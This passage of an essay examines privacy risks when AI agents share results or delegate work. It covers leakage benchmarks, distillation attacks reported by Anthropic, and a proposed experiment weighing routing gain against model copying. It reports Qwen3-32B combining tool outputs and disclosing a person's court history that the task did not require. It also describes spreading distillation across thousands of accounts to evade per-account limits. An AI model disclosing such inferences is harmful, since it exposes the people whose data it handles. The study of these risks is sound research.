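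Agents can also combine pieces of information to reveal a secret that no single source contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents disclose sensitive conclusions that can be drawn only by combining several tool results. In one background check, one tool showed a marker in a person's records and another explained what such markers meant. Qwen3-32B combined the two results and reported that the person had a history of custody and court proceedings, though the task didn't require it. GPT-5.4 finished the task without mentioning that history.

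The benchmark scores completed tasks and leaks separately. Otherwise an agent that refused every task would look perfectly private. A language model did much of the scoring and agreed with human reviewers on completion and leaks 90.3% of the time, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

An owner can tell an agent what to keep secret, but only if the owner has thought of it beforehand. *MAGPIE* (2025) compares negotiations between agents with and without such instructions. With them, each agent receives a list of its private facts and a warning about penalties for disclosing them. Without them, it has the same facts but must judge from its role and the context which are private. GPT-5 then reads the whole conversation and marks each fact as fully, partly or not at all disclosed. Hints count as partial leaks because the other side may work out the rest.

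These tests all used invented secrets, but Anthropic says it received real ones from the companies it accuses of distillation. Requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude included internal code and working login details from several large Chinese companies. Requests from Xiaomi's users, which Xiaomi replayed through Claude, contained names, contact details and company data. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, and Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told them their requests were going to Claude.

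A client's secrets can therefore be at greater risk than the delegate's. B might reveal much of its skill only after thousands of reports, but the client hands over the whole contract with the first task.

### What protection costs

Defenders of closed agents can reply that a copy of B may lack B's knowledge. A model trained on B's reports might flag the right clauses without containing B's database or any reason for its warnings. This is a good reply if the concern is what observers can learn about B's beliefs, but it doesn't help B's owner, who loses customers to the copy whether or not it has that knowledge.

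A good copy might also make B's beliefs easier to study. The extraction theorem of Richens and colleagues relies on long, artificial goals, which B could refuse to pursue but could not stop a copy from pursuing. The observer would be extracting the copy's model of the world, however, which would match B's only where B's reports had shaped it.

Limits on use are a more practical protection, because choosing an agent takes fewer results than copying one. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, a client limited to 100 contracts with each could pick the better one about 95% of the time. It would have too few results, though, to compare them on many separate kinds of task. B would also have to turn away paying clients after their hundredth contract.

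Per-account limits are also easy to evade. The 3,500 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba's busiest period could collect 350,000 answers under a limit of 100 answers each. Providers therefore need to work out which accounts belong together. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

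Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that Anthropic measured this by the amount of reasoning distillers extracted. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much worse the resulting copies are. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, a copier could make up some of the loss with visible answers and further training.

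These restrictions also affect honest clients. The Straits Times reports that the system's false-positive rate is less than 0.1%. If that is a rate per legitimate request, the system could wrongly block up to 1,000 in every million. On several Claude models, Anthropic also stops new developer accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning, although it acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses.

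Replacing transcripts with summaries can make routing worse too. A delegator that never sees the start of an attempt can't use it to predict failure. A summary can also combine tasks that a delegator should treat separately, as the single rate per skill did in Qiao's software test. Separate rates for isolated and chained problems reveal hardly anything more about how the agents work, so in that case a slightly longer summary would be better than either a single rate or full transcripts.

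A trusted intermediary could keep the transcripts and give clients only success rates. It could also test agents on a client's own kind of work if the client shared some examples. But the intermediary would hold everyone's records. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations that intermediaries had logged and sold through data vendors. Tom's Hardware notes that this kind of trade is hard to stop because the conversations come from legitimate accounts. An intermediary that deleted each answer after marking it would have much less to sell, but nobody could check its marks later.

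### Measuring routing gain and exposure together

The router benchmarks measured accuracy and cost, while the leakage benchmarks measured what agents disclosed. Researchers could measure routing performance and disclosure on the same record to find out how much exposure a given improvement in routing requires. They would need several delegates with different strengths, a large set of tasks with known answers, and a private database of 200 invented court rulings for each delegate. The rulings would help with some of the tasks, and because they were invented, an observer could learn them only from the delegate.

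After every delegate had attempted every task, the researchers would release the record in increasingly detailed versions:

| Version of the record | What a router could use | What an observer might recover |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate per agent | The best agent overall | Almost nothing |
| Success rates by skill and kind of task | The best agent for each kind | Each agent's strengths and gaps |
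| Task texts with a mark for each attempt | Results on similar tasks | The clients' tasks |
| Full answers | Typical errors in earlier work | A copy of the skill, and any rulings the answers mention |
| Answers with reasoning | Signs that an agent was guessing | Reasons that the answers leave out |

For each version, one team would build the best router it could, and another would try to copy the delegates and discover their rulings. The researchers would score routing on new tasks by

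routing gain = (router − best single agent) / (perfect hindsight − best single agent),

where each term is the average value of the work minus its cost. They would score copying by

copying = (student after training − student before) / (delegate − student before),

where each term is a success rate. If a delegate succeeds on 80% of tasks and training raises the student from 40% to 60%, the student has made up half the difference. For the rulings, the score would be the share that the second team got right, minus the share it could guess without the record. With 200 rulings per delegate, chance would shift that delegate's share by at most about 7 percentage points in 95% of tests.

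The copying team should train its students further with reinforcement learning, since Javaheri and colleagues found that defences can fail at that stage. Because of the result on subliminal learning, it should also use one student with the same starting weights as the delegate and one with different weights. Repeating the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks would show what happens at the scale of a single client and of a router that serves many clients.

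A final test could show whether a copy had learned why the delegate flagged certain clauses, or only which ones it flagged. The researchers would announce that a new law had overturned some of the invented rulings, without listing the affected clauses. The delegate could look up which rulings the law covered and stop flagging those clauses. A copy that kept flagging them would not have learned the delegate's reason.

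If giving the router more than a mark for each attempt did not improve routing, and copying an agent required its full answers, delegators could share the marks and keep the answers private. They would still have to protect the task texts, perhaps by sharing only success rates for each kind of task. If adding answers and reasoning to the record did improve routing, each owner would have to decide how much of its agent's skill to let others copy in exchange for better-matched work.
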